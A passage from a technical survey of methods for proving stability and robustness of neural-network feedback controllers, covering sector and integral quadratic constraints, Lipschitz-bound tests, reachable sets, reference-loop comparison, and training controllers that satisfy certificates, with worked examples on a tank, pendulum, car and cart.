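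−0.083x² − 0.007xw − 0.15w²,

which is negative unless x and w are both zero. The added term is never negative when |x| is at most 2, so V must fall. The set where V is at most 1 is exactly the interval from −2 to 2.

An equilibrium may also lie away from zero, for example when a heater must run continuously to hold the target temperature. In that case, Yin and colleagues draw the sector's lines through the neuron's operating point instead of the origin. This is useful for networks with biases, whose neurons often have non-zero inputs at equilibrium.

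### From intervals to an ellipsoid

To apply this to a deep network, Yin and colleagues first separate its linear maps from its activations. They collect the inputs of all neurons, from every layer, in one long vector v and their outputs in another, w. The network becomes

(u, v) = N(x, w, 1), w = φ(v),

where the matrix N contains all the weights and biases. This is the linear fractional form again, with the neurons as the diagonal block.

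Each neuron needs an interval for its input. The user chooses intervals for the first layer, and interval propagation computes the rest. The range of each first-layer input determines the range of that neuron's output. If output j lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ, a second-layer neuron with weights yⱼ and bias b has an input within

Σ |yⱼ|rⱼ of the value Σ yⱼcⱼ + b.

The same calculation continues through the layers, and each interval gives a sector for its neuron.

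The intervals can widen quickly. Suppose 32 first-layer tanh neurons have inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and a second-layer neuron combines their outputs with weights of size 0.3. Its input may then lie between about −0.96 and 0.96. The first-layer neurons have a lower sector slope of 0.997, but the second-layer neuron's is only 0.78. Part of this widening is an artefact, because interval propagation ignores how signals depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same output and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the calculated interval still includes nonzero values. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that such bounds become uninformative when the set of inputs is large.

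The remaining task is to find a Lyapunov function V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where x* is the equilibrium. The first condition is an LMI that requires

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all non-zero deviations from equilibrium. Here Δvᵢ and Δwᵢ are the deviations in neuron i's input and output, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the slopes of its local sector. The unknowns are P and the weights λᵢ ≥ 0. The sum is non-negative while every neuron stays within its interval, so V falls.

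But a falling V does not by itself keep the neurons within their intervals. With several state variables, one neuron's input can grow for a few steps even while V falls, as the first tank's deviation could feed the second in the two-tank example. The theorem therefore adds a second condition for each first-layer neuron:

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ (v̄ᵢ − v*ᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the neuron's row of incoming weights and v*ᵢ its input at equilibrium. The left-hand side is the square of the furthest that the neuron's input can move from equilibrium while V is at most 1. The set where V is at most 1 is an ellipsoid, and the condition keeps all of it inside the chosen intervals. The later layers need no extra condition, since interval propagation has already covered them.

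The proof then follows by induction. If the state starts in the ellipsoid, the sector bounds hold and V falls, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid and the bounds still hold. The state never leaves the ellipsoid and converges to the equilibrium, so the ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction, though the true region may be much larger or have a different shape.

The size of the ellipsoid depends on the first-layer intervals. Widening them leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, which can make the LMI impossible to satisfy. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of intervals and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

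### Uncertain plants and the off-by-one constraint

A second theorem covers plants with an uncertainty block. Yin and colleagues describe the block with an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) and add the states of its filter to V. The semidefinite program solves jointly for P, the weights on the neurons, and the multiplier for the uncertainty. Because the proof moves forwards in time, it uses hard IQCs, whose sums are non-negative at every finite time. The resulting ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction of every plant in the stated set, provided the uncertainty block starts at rest.

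IQCs also allow a more precise description of the neurons than a sector bound, which covers gains that vary with time. The off-by-one constraint, a simple Zames–Falb multiplier, compares successive steps. For a tanh neuron it can take the form

Σ w(t)[(v(t) − w(t)) − (v(t−1) − w(t−1))] ≥ 0,

summed up to any time, where both signals are zero before the start. It holds because v − tanh(v) and tanh(v) both increase with v.

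Suppose a component receives a constant input of 1 and outputs 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Every value fits the sector [0, 1]. But the terms of the sum are 0.25, −0.24, 0.15 and −0.24, which add up to −0.08, so the off-by-one constraint excludes this component. Yin and colleagues make the constraint even more precise by using the smallest slope of tanh on the neuron's interval.

### The pendulum and the vehicle

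The first example is an inverted pendulum, a 0.15 kg mass on a 0.5 m rod, which a motor has to keep upright with at most 0.7 Nm of torque. Yin and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons by policy gradient. They kept all its biases at zero so that the upright position was an equilibrium.

Gravity exerts a torque of about 0.736 sin θ Nm on this pendulum when it leans at an angle θ. Beyond about 72 degrees, that exceeds the motor's limit of 0.7 Nm, so if the pendulum is at rest there, no controller can stop it from falling further. The proof covers a smaller range of angles. Yin and colleagues treated the difference between θ and sin θ as an uncertainty and bounded it with a local sector for angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees. They used another local sector to describe the motor's limit. The program found an ellipsoid within these bounds, which proves that the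 pendulum returns upright from every angle and speed inside it.

The proof limits the inputs of the first-layer neurons to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than 0.4 per cent. The first layer is therefore almost linear throughout the certified region, so this example is only a mild test of how well the method handles nonlinear neurons.

The second example is a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The model's four state variables are the car's distance from the lane edge, its angle to the road and the rates at which these change. The controller again had two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and it could turn the front wheels by at most 30 degrees. Training used roads with varying curvature, but the stability proof assumes a straight road.

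Yin and colleagues added an unknown linear system with a gain of at most 0.1 at the steering input. The proof therefore covers every steering actuator whose response has a linear dynamic error of up to 10 per cent, including one that is slightly slow or slightly weak. They ran the analysis with and without the off-by-one constraint:

| Measure | Local sectors only | With the off-by-one constraint |
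|---|---|---|
| Determinant of P⁻¹ (larger means more volume) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest first-layer interval limit that allows a proof | 0.67 | 1.4 |

For the first row, they set the interval limit to 0.6 in both cases. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant as they state, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.9 when the determinant rose by a factor of 3.4. The second row shows that the proof could tolerate behaviour that was much less linear. The lower slope of the tanh sector falls from 0.87 at an interval limit of 0.67 to 0.63 at a limit of 1.4.

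The extra precision makes the program larger. The constraint uses one value per neuron from the previous step, which adds 64 states to V. The matrix P then has at least 68 rows instead of the four required for the car's state alone, and its number of unknowns rises from 10 to at least 2,346.

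## 2021 to 2026: tighter tests, larger networks and other kinds of proof

The car example shows both weaknesses of the early certificates for deep networks. Adding the off-by-one constraint almost doubled the volume of the certified region, so the sector bounds alone had been too conservative, but it also made the program far larger. Since 2021 researchers have looked for more precise descriptions of neurons and for tests whose size does not grow with the network, but rarely for both at once.

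### Zames–Falb constraints that look ahead

The off-by-one constraint compares each input only with the previous one, while the full Zames–Falb family also allows comparisons with later inputs and over longer gaps. In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) brought this wider family into the analysis of neural network loops.

They had to deal with a problem of timing. A proof about a region of attraction needs hard constraints, but the look-ahead constraint Σ (x(t) − x(t+1))φ(x(t)) ≥ 0 is soft, so its sum can be negative at a finite time. The remedy is to add each product to the sum only when both of its factors are known. With a look-ahead of one step, this gives

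Σ (x(t)φ(x(t)) − x(t)φ(x(t−1))) ≥ 0, summed up to any time,

where both signals are zero before the start. If φ is tanh and x takes the values 1, 3 and then 0 forever, the terms are 0.76, 0.70 and then zeros, so the running sum is never negative. In the original order the first term was negative.

Pauli and her co-authors then analysed the same car and controller. They measured the size of the certified ellipsoid by the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. A smaller trace generally means a larger ellipsoid.

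| Constraints on the neurons | Trace | Largest interval limit that allows a proof | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector bounds | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.9 seconds |
| Also one step back | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 2 minutes |
| Also one step ahead | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 35 minutes |

Looking back accounts for nearly all the improvement. If the ellipsoid kept its shape, the drop in trace from 3.842 to 2.726 would make every axis about 19 per cent longer. Looking ahead would add another 0.5 per cent but take 17 times the computing time.

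Pauli and colleagues trained a different controller, a network of ten tanh neurons, to balance a linear model of a pendulum. Look-ahead constraints on each neuron separately hardly enlarged the certified region. Constraints that compared different neurons, using the fact that they all apply the same function, clearly enlarged it. These comparisons take a lot of computation, because their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. For tanh, they also require a network without biases, because biases make each neuron work around a different point of the curve, and relative to those points the neurons no longer apply the same function.

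### Facts that hold only for ReLU

In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks*, Grönqvist and Rantzer (2022) observed that work on neural networks had used only a small part of the available theory. They compiled a library of integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) for common activation functions and added new ones for ReLU.

The new constraints build on the three conditions that describe a ReLU exactly, w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. The product of two quantities that are never negative is never negative either, so any two neurons i and j satisfy

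wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 and (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0.

Their example is a network that returns its input unchanged:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Call the two neurons' outputs w₁ and w₂. The equalities w₁(w₁ − x) = 0 and w₂(w₂ + x) = 0 give

x² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (x − w₁ + w₂)² + 4w₁w₂.

The right-hand side is never negative, because w₁w₂ ≥ 0, so the output is never larger than the input. The proven gain is therefore 1, which is the exact gain.

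A test that uses only the neurons' slopes gives a looser bound of 2, because it cannot rule out both neurons having a slope of 1 at once. In that case, a change of d in the input would change the output by d − (−d) = 2d, but the real neurons are never both active. With ten copies of the network in sequence, the bound becomes 1,024, although the whole chain still returns its input unchanged.

In the tank example, with u = −kN(x), the feedback loop's true stability limit is k = 1.5. The ReLU facts prove stability all the way up to that limit, the slopes alone prove it up to 0.75, and the small-gain theorem with a Lipschitz bound of 2 proves it only up to 0.25.

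Biases are easier to handle for ReLU than for tanh, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Grönqvist and Rantzer rescale each neuron's signals by the distance of its operating point from zero. Every neuron then applies one of three functions, depending on whether that point is positive, negative or zero, and constraints between neurons that apply the same function remain valid.

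The inequalities also hold between signals at different times, since wᵢ(t)wⱼ(t−1) cannot be negative either. Grönqvist and Rantzer's library includes a continuous-time version that holds over all time. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a discrete-time version that holds at every finite time and proved that it includes the corresponding constraints for general slope-restricted functions as a special case.

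They tried it on a two-neuron recurrent network and computed upper bounds on the network's gain. The horizon is the number of past steps that the constraints can use.

| Horizon | Bound from slope constraints | Bound from ReLU constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.22 | 4.017 |
| 1 | 1.787 | 1.554 |
| 2 | 1.698 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 1.698 | 1.136 |

Most of the improvement again comes from the first step of memory. Further steps tighten the bound from the ReLU constraints but not the one from the slope constraints. The last bound is close to the true gain, which is at least 1 because a single pulse of size 1 into the first neuron produces an output pulse of size 1 and nothing afterwards.

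The computation took 1.3 seconds for two neurons. For 64 neurons, the same constraints with a horizon of 3 would have tens of thousands of unknowns.

### Comparing two runs of the same loop

All these tests are hard to use on large networks. Each neuron's output is a separate signal in the proof, so the matrix in the semidefinite program (SDP) has at least one row per neuron. A network with 80 layers of 50 neurons gives a matrix with more than 4,000 rows and 8 million distinct entries. A small-gain test needs only the network's Lipschitz constant, so the test itself does not grow with depth.

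Because a Lipschitz constant compares two outputs, it leads to a proof that compares two runs of a loop. The matching measure for the whole loop is its incremental gain. Wang and colleagues define √γ as a bound on this gain if, for any two disturbances d and d′ and up to any time,

Σ ‖e − e′‖² ≤ γ Σ ‖d − d′‖² + a constant,

where e and e′ are the resulting errors. The constant depends only on the two starting states and is zero if they are equal. The definition does not mention an equilibrium, which is useful because biases can shift an equilibrium or remove it.

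A finite incremental gain is a stronger property than a finite ordinary gain. Suppose that the tank has a controller that does nothing below a deviation of 2, then reacts steeply, and levels off at 3:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − N(x(t)) + d(t), N(x) = 3ReLU(x − 2) − 3ReLU(x − 3).

The ratio N(x)/x lies between 0 and 1, so without disturbances every deviation shrinks by at least half at each step, and the ordinary gain is at most 2. With a constant disturbance of 2.75, the loop has an equilibrium at 2.5, but the slope there is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so small deviations from it grow. A run that starts at 2.5 stays there, while one that starts at 2.6 ends up swinging between 1.5 and 3.5. The two runs receive the same disturbance but never come together, so the loop has no finite incremental gain.

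The incremental small-gain test multiplies the plant's incremental gain by the network's Lipschitz constant and requires the product to be below one. For a linear plant, the incremental gain equals the ordinary gain. Wang and colleagues write the test as a linear matrix inequality (LMI) that also covers uncertainty blocks and returns a bound on the incremental gain. The LMI's size depends on the network's number of outputs but not on its other dimensions.

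### Lipschitz bounds one layer at a time

The test still requires a Lipschitz bound, and LipSDP, the program that computes a good one, also has a row for every neuron. Its matrix has a helpful structure, however, because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. A method called ECLipsE uses this to work through the network one layer at a time. It carries forward a matrix Ξ that summarises the layers so far:

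Ξ_next = −2Λ − ΛWΞ⁻¹WᵀΛ.

W is the layer's weight matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one non-negative weight per neuron. With a single neuron per layer, W, Λ and Ξ are all ordinary numbers. If Ξ starts at −1 and the first layer has W = 2, then Ξ_next = −2Λ + 4Λ², which is lowest at Λ = 1/4, where it equals −1/4. A second layer with W = 3 gives −1/36. After each layer, Ξ is −1 divided by the square of the Lipschitz bound so far, which is 2 after the first layer and 6 after the second. With several neurons per layer, Ξ also records which combinations of signals the earlier layers amplify most, information that the product bound doesn't use.

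ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer, so its running time grows in proportion to depth but its memory use does not. Faster variants replace each small SDP with a formula and usually give looser bounds. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue optimization problem, which simpler algorithms can solve with less memory. In theory it reaches the same bound as LipSDP.

### Keeping the link between plant and network

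A Lipschitz bound leaves out the direction in which the controller pushes. A method that Wang, Seiler, Dullerud and Hu published in September 2026 keeps some of that information without putting every neuron into one large optimization problem.

Let v be the change in the network's input between two runs, and w the change in its output. The method summarises the network by one inequality,

vᵀY₁v + 2vᵀY₃w + wᵀY₂w ≤ 0,

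and searches for matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ that make it true of the network and sufficient for the proof about the plant. The small-gain test is the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₃ = 0 and Y₂ = I/L², which reduces to ‖w‖ ≤ L‖v‖. The cross term Y₃ can express direction. For the tank's controller −k tanh(x), with w as the change in k tanh(x), the inequality w² − kvw ≤ 0 is the slope restriction, and it leads to the limit of 1.5.

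Wang and colleagues prove that splitting the large LMI in this way loses nothing if one can search over all the unknowns together. That search would be as large as the original, so they alternate:

1. Choose Y₁ and run a fast Lipschitz method to set the neuron weights in every layer except the last.
2. Keep these fixed and search for Y₂, Y₃, the last layer's weights and the Lyapunov matrix P.
3. If this gives no proof, keep the neuron weights, Y₂ and Y₃ fixed and search for a better Y₁ and a new P. If there is still no proof, return to step 1 with the new Y₁.

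The size of the LMIs in step 2 depends on the widths of the last two layers and the size of the plant model, but not on the network's depth. In one example, the largest of these LMIs has 104 rows, whereas the full program has 1,004 rows for 20 layers and 4,004 for 80. Like D-K iteration, the alternation can miss a proof that exists, so failing to find one within the permitted ten rounds does not show that there is none.

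They compared three kinds of test on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The two synthetic plants have one and five state variables, each with an uncertainty block, and their networks have 50 neurons per layer. The numbers are upper bounds on the incremental gain, with the best available Lipschitz method in the last two columns:

| Loop | Full SDP | Small gain | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
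| One state, 80 layers | out of memory | 7.28 | 6.49 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

In the first row, the small-gain bound is 14 per cent above the full SDP's, and the new method's bound is 0.5 per cent above it. An older technique that splits the large matrix into small overlapping blocks matched the full SDP's bounds but also ran out of memory at 80 layers. Wang and colleagues report that the new method takes about as long as the small-gain test, but their times cover one check at the final bound and not the search for it.

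The result depends heavily on the Lipschitz method. For the one-state plant with 100 layers, the new method gives 6.49 with EP-LipSDP but 10.32 with one of the fast variants. The plain small-gain test with EP-LipSDP gives 7.35, so a good Lipschitz estimate can help more than the improved link to the plant. At 5,000 layers, EP-LipSDP ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour, which left only the fast variants.

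In the docking example, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) does the basic steering, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The model lets the thrust in each direction differ from the command by up to 5 per cent, but it puts no limit on the regulator's thrust. The bound is on how strongly thrust disturbances can affect position and velocity. The full SDP could still handle this network, so the example tests accuracy more than scale.

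The proof depends on the regulator because these tests use the global slope range from 0 to 1, so they cannot certify a network that stabilises an unstable plant by itself. They also have the weakness of slope constraints that the network N(x) illustrated. The new method's bound is close to the full SDP's, but the full SDP's bound may be far above the true gain.

A successful test also doesn't prove that the loop settles. If the tank's coefficient alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 and the controller has a bias, u = −tanh(x − 1), the difference between any two runs shrinks by at least 30 per cent per step. All runs therefore approach one another, but they keep swinging between about 0.43 and 0.82. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind and add that if one run settles, all the others must settle at the same point.

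### Other kinds of proof

IQC and small-gain tests assume most of the loop is linear and treat the rest as a bounded block. Other methods work with the nonlinear equations directly, prove something other than stability, or compare the loop with one that engineers already trust.

| Method | What it proves | Suitable plants | Main driver of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQC and small-gain tests | Stability or a gain bound for a whole class of model errors | Linear, with bounded blocks | Number of neurons, or width of the last layers |
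| Lyapunov function checked box by box | Return to equilibrium from a stated region | Nonlinear, with equations that one can bound over a box | Number of state variables |
| Sum-of-squares program | Return to equilibrium from a stated region | Polynomial, possibly with bounded blocks | Number of variables and degree of the polynomials |
| Reachable sets | No unsafe state within a limited time | Nonlinear or switching | Length of time and size of the starting set |
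| Comparison with a reference loop | Output stays close to that of a trusted loop | Linear, with bounded blocks | Number of network inputs and outputs |

**Learned Lyapunov functions.** A quadratic V gives an ellipsoidal estimate of the region of attraction, which may fit the true region badly. An engineer can instead train a second network to serve as V and check that V falls throughout a region. Bound propagation computes limits on the change in V over a whole box of states, just as interval propagation gave limits on the neurons' inputs. If the limits are too loose, branch and bound splits the box, as it split parameter ranges in μ-analysis.

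The original tank with k = 1 shows how this works, with V = x². For x between 0.55 and 1, the term 0.5x lies between 0.275 and 0.5, and tanh(x) lies between 0.50 and 0.76. The next state therefore lies between −0.49 and 0, which is closer to zero than any state in the box, so V falls. For the larger box from 0.1 to 1, the same calculation allows a next state of −0.71, which is too far from zero to prove that V falls from a start at 0.1. Repeatedly halving the parts that fail produces seven boxes that all pass.

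Checking a finite number of boxes cannot extend the proof to the equilibrium at zero, because the change in V shrinks to zero there. The proof has to cover a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately, for example with a linear model and a quadratic V. As with the ellipsoids, V must also have a level set that lies entirely inside the checked region. The number of boxes rises quickly with dimension. Ten divisions per variable give 10,000 boxes for four state variables and a trillion for twelve.

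Adding a dimension to the box can account for an uncertain constant, but not for unknown dynamics, whose output depends on past inputs. The work by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak described at the start handles unknown dynamics by checking a box that also contains the uncertain signals.

Sum-of-squares programs use an SDP to search for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. They extend the S-procedure by allowing the weights on the constraints to be polynomials instead of constants. For the plant x′ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²). The weight 2x² on the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 proves that V falls whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero, and no linear model could show where this region ends.

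*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 method that combines sum-of-squares programs with IQCs to find regions of attraction for uncertain nonlinear systems. Neural networks make these programs large because tanh is not a polynomial, so each neuron needs its own variable and constraints. A degree-4 polynomial in four state variables leads to a matrix with 15 rows, and adding 64 neurons raises this to 2,415.

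To compute **reachable sets**, the engineer starts with a set of possible states and finds, step by step, a set that contains every state the loop could reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the time the computation covers. The plant need not be stable, which suits tasks that end after a known time, such as a landing.

Errors accumulate from step to step. If the tank with k = 1 starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, a set of width 0.2, the true set shrinks to a width of 0.016 after one step and 0.007 after two. Simple interval arithmetic gives widths of 0.18 and then 0.26, because it allows the x in 0.5x and the x in tanh(x) to take different values. After more steps the computed set becomes useless, although the loop is stable.

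Better methods track how the state depends on its starting value. Zenati and colleagues describe work from 2021 that does this for tanh and sigmoid networks with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed bound on their error. Grönqvist and Rantzer cite a 2020 method that uses the quadratic constraints on neurons to compute reachable sets by SDP.

**Comparison with a reference loop.** The Keep-Close method starts from a loop whose controller engineers already trust. It bounds the difference between that loop's output ŷ and the output y of the uncertain plant under the network, when both start from the same state. The difference between the two control actions splits into

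Λ(y − ŷ) + ε(ŷ).

Λ contains the network's slopes, each between known limits, and ε is the network's error in imitating the trusted controller. An IQC test then gives a number γ such that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²).

This covers a loop that follows a changing target, whereas a region of attraction concerns only the return to a fixed point. A related test limits the largest difference at any moment. The size of these tests depends on the number of slopes, not the number of neurons. A network with six inputs and three outputs has 18 slopes, so an analyst who checks every combination of their extreme values must check 262,144 combinations.

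In the preprint, Zenati and colleagues apply the method to a one-joint robot arm and report γ = 0.05669. The ratio reached about 0.045 and 0.051 in two simulations. The evidence for a guarantee is weak, though, because they took the limits on the imitation error from a plot, which shows only that the error stays between −0.2 and 0.2. An error within those limits could push the arm steadily to one side while the reference loop rests at zero, and the ratio would then be 1. The printed equations also replace −10 sin θ with −9θ + 10(θ − sin θ), where the first coefficient should be −10.

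Zenati and Aouf (2026) published a journal version under the same title, with the same two case studies, the robot arm and an Apollo lander. They present the method as a worst-case analysis of a network controller in an uncertain environment. Such an analysis is a certificate only if the limits on ε are proved over the whole operating range, which bound propagation could do.

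## 2021 to 2026: training controllers that satisfy a certificate

Most of the tests so far are attempts to prove something about a finished controller. If the controller fails, the engineer can't tell whether the loop is fragile, like the nominally trained tank with k = 1.4, or the test is too conservative to certify a robust one. Training on an ordinary reward doesn't push the weights towards a robust loop, let alone one that a particular test can certify.

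Researchers have therefore built the guarantee into training in several ways, which the tank can illustrate. If the tank's coefficient may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a semidefinite program (SDP) can prove stability for every positive k below 1.3. An engineer could train k as usual and reset it to 1.29 whenever a training step takes it higher. The engineer could also write k = 1.3/(1 + e^(−θ)) and train θ, since every real θ gives a k between 0 and 1.3. A third option is to leave k free and correct each action before it reaches the heater. A fourth is to adjust k and the proof together during training, then run a final check.

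### Projection onto the certified set

Resetting one number is easy, but a network has many weights, and the set of weights that pass a test has a complicated shape. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, solved this problem for controllers of the form

z′ = A_K z + B_w w + B_y y

v = C_v z + D_vw w + D_vy y

u = C_u z + D_uw w + D_uy y, with w = φ(v).

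Here y is the measurement, z is the controller's memory, and v and w are the inputs and outputs of its neurons. The controller is again in linear fractional form, with the neurons as the nonlinear block.

The neurons' outputs w appear in the equation for their inputs, so the equations define w only implicitly. In a feedforward network, each layer depends only on earlier ones, so one can solve for w a layer at a time. If neurons can feed back into themselves, there may be more than one solution. For example, the equation w = ReLU(2w − 1) holds for both w = 0 and w = 1. Training therefore has to keep D_vw within limits that guarantee a single solution.

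The certificate is a dissipation inequality with a quadratic V = xᵀPx, where x now contains the states of both plant and controller. It can prove stability, a bound on the gain, or passivity. The inequality includes the neurons' sector bounds, weighted by a diagonal matrix Λ. For a fixed controller, it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P and Λ. But in a projection the controller is also unknown, so the inequality contains products of unknowns, the same difficulty as in D-K iteration.

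A change of variables removes these products. It is easiest to follow for a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu with a controller u = Kx that measures every state. Stability requires

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) < 0,

which contains the product PBK. Multiply the inequality on both sides by R = P⁻¹, and treat the product KR as a new unknown, N. The condition becomes

AR + RAᵀ + BN + NᵀBᵀ < 0,

which is linear in R and N. Any solution with R positive definite gives back a controller, K = NR⁻¹. For the plant x′ = x + u the condition is simply r + n < 0, and the solution r = 1, n = −3 gives the controller u = −3x.

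The same idea works for the neurons. The program searches for Λ and for the product ΛD_vw, then divides each row of the product by its weight to recover D_vw. A controller with memory that receives only y needs a longer substitution, which Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali introduced for H-infinity control in 1997. It uses one block of P and one block of P⁻¹, and combines the other unknowns into products with them. Junnarkar and colleagues prove that if the controller has as many states as the plant, a controller with a certificate of this kind exists exactly when the new LMI has a solution. The multiplier that describes the plant's uncertainty has to stay fixed during this search.

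Each round of training then has up to four steps:

1. Take an ordinary reinforcement learning step to raise the reward.
2. With the new controller fixed, search for P and Λ. If the search succeeds, keep the controller and start the next round.
3. If it fails, translate the controller into the new variables and find the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. This point supplies a new P and Λ.
4. With P and Λ fixed, the inequality is convex in the original weights. Find the certified controller nearest to the one from step 1.

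Step 4 is needed because the nearest point in the new variables may not correspond to the nearest controller. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried training the new variables directly, but the results varied more between runs and the reward sometimes dropped suddenly.

The SDPs limit the size of the network. When the neurons far outnumber the signals that enter and leave the loop, the work in steps 3 and 4 grows with the sixth power of the number of states plus neurons. Doubling the number of neurons in a large network multiplies that work by about 64 and the work of the check in step 2 by about 16. By this formula, one projection for a network of 256 neurons would take millions of times as much work as one for the 16-neuron network used in the experiments.

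### The price in reward

One test plant was an inverted pendulum with the same mass and length as the one Yin and colleagues had analysed. The controller measured only the angle. The reward penalised only torque, and if the pendulum fell, the run ended with no further penalty. Networks without a guarantee therefore learned to do nothing. The certified network had to keep the pendulum up, and it did so with about a tenth of the penalty incurred by a linear controller with the same guarantee, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright. The proof covers only motions within half a turn in either direction, because it relies on a sector bound for the sine function that holds only in that range.

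The other plant was a cart carrying an upright steel rod that can bend. Training used a four-state model that includes the bending. The certificate used a two-state model of a rigid rod with an uncertainty block of gain at most 0.1. Junnarkar and colleagues chose this bound so that the resulting set of models contains the flexible one. They required a gain of at most 0.99 from disturbances in the force to the cart's position and speed. The reward was high when both the state and the force were small, and its maximum was 4,000 per run.

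Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, used the same cart, reward and training method but required a disk margin instead. Their choice of disk guarantees stability if the loop's gain changes by any factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or if its phase shifts by up to 20 degrees. They chose this kind of requirement because aviation regulators already set rules in terms of gain and phase margins. They applied the margin only to the rigid model and made no separate allowance for bending.

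| Experiment | Networks with no guarantee | Certified network, 16 neurons | Linear controller with the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stability | Almost no cost, but the pendulum falls | About a tenth of the linear controller's cost | Highest cost |
| Cart, bounded gain | Highest reward, but an unstable loop | Close to the uncertified network of the same type | Much lower |
| Cart, disk margin | About 3,000 | About 2,250 | About 1,500 |

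In the last row, the guarantee appears to reduce the reward by a quarter. That figure probably overstates the reduction. In the bounded-gain experiment, which used the same cart and reward, the uncertified networks scored highly by using little force and never stabilised the cart. A fairer comparison would be with the best network that stabilises the cart, but neither experiment provides one. The comparison with linear control is more informative. Under the same margin requirement, the network's reward was about 50 per cent higher than the linear controller's. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

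Junnarkar and colleagues also tried avoiding the SDPs by penalizing the reward whenever the certificate's matrix had a positive eigenvalue. On the pendulum, this worked about as well as projection. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce certified controllers in all three runs also kept them close to their starting point, and they earned only about a quarter of the projected network's reward.

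Larger networks did not help. The average cost on the pendulum, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.00 with 8 neurons to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32 because training became unstable. Projecting only once every 20 steps raised the cost to 0.23. The standard setting appears three times in these tests, with costs of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, so small differences mean little, but 0.27 and 0.23 are well outside that range.

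### Parameters that are always safe

Projection is unnecessary if every setting of the weights already satisfies the certificate. Take a controller with one memory variable, z(t+1) = αz(t) + βy(t), whose output is z. Its gain is |β|/(1 − |α|). To keep the gain at or below a chosen γ, train two unrestricted numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and set

α = tanh(θ₁), β = γ(1 − |α|)tanh(θ₂).

No value of θ₁ or θ₂ can break the limit, so ordinary gradient descent can change them freely, using the chain rule to differentiate through the two formulas. For matrices, XᵀX + εI is positive definite for every matrix X and every positive ε, so training can adjust X instead of testing whether a matrix is positive definite.

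Revay, Wang and Manchester found such formulas for a broad class of neural networks, which they named recurrent equilibrium networks. These networks have the same structure as the implicit controllers above, with linear equations, a memory, and neurons whose outputs solve an equation at each step. *Optimal distributed control with stability guarantees*, by Saccani, Massai and colleagues, describes the construction as a smooth function that takes any list of numbers and a chosen γ, and returns the matrices of a network whose gain never exceeds γ.

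If such a network acted directly on the measurements, the proof would be an ordinary small-gain proof, with all its conservatism. The Youla parameterisation gives the network a different input. In the version for a stable plant, the controller runs a copy of the plant model and subtracts the predicted state from the measured one. For the tank, with d as an outside disturbance and R as any stable system, this gives

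x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

d̂(t) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − u(t−1)

u = R(d̂).

If the model is exact, d̂(t) equals d(t−1) and the controller's actions cancel out of R's input, so there is no feedback around R. If R is stable, a disturbance of finite energy produces an action of finite energy. Because the tank is also stable, the disturbance and the action together produce a temperature signal of finite energy.

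Suppose R multiplies its input by −q, and a single disturbance moves the temperature to x = 1. The controller applies −q, so the next state is 0.5 − q. The model predicts this state exactly, so d̂ is zero, the controller does nothing more, and the deviation halves at every step from then on. With q = 0.5, the deviation disappears at once. With q = 1,000, the next state is an absurd −999.5, but the temperature still returns to its target. Direct feedback, u = −kx, by contrast, makes the tank unstable once k reaches 1.5.

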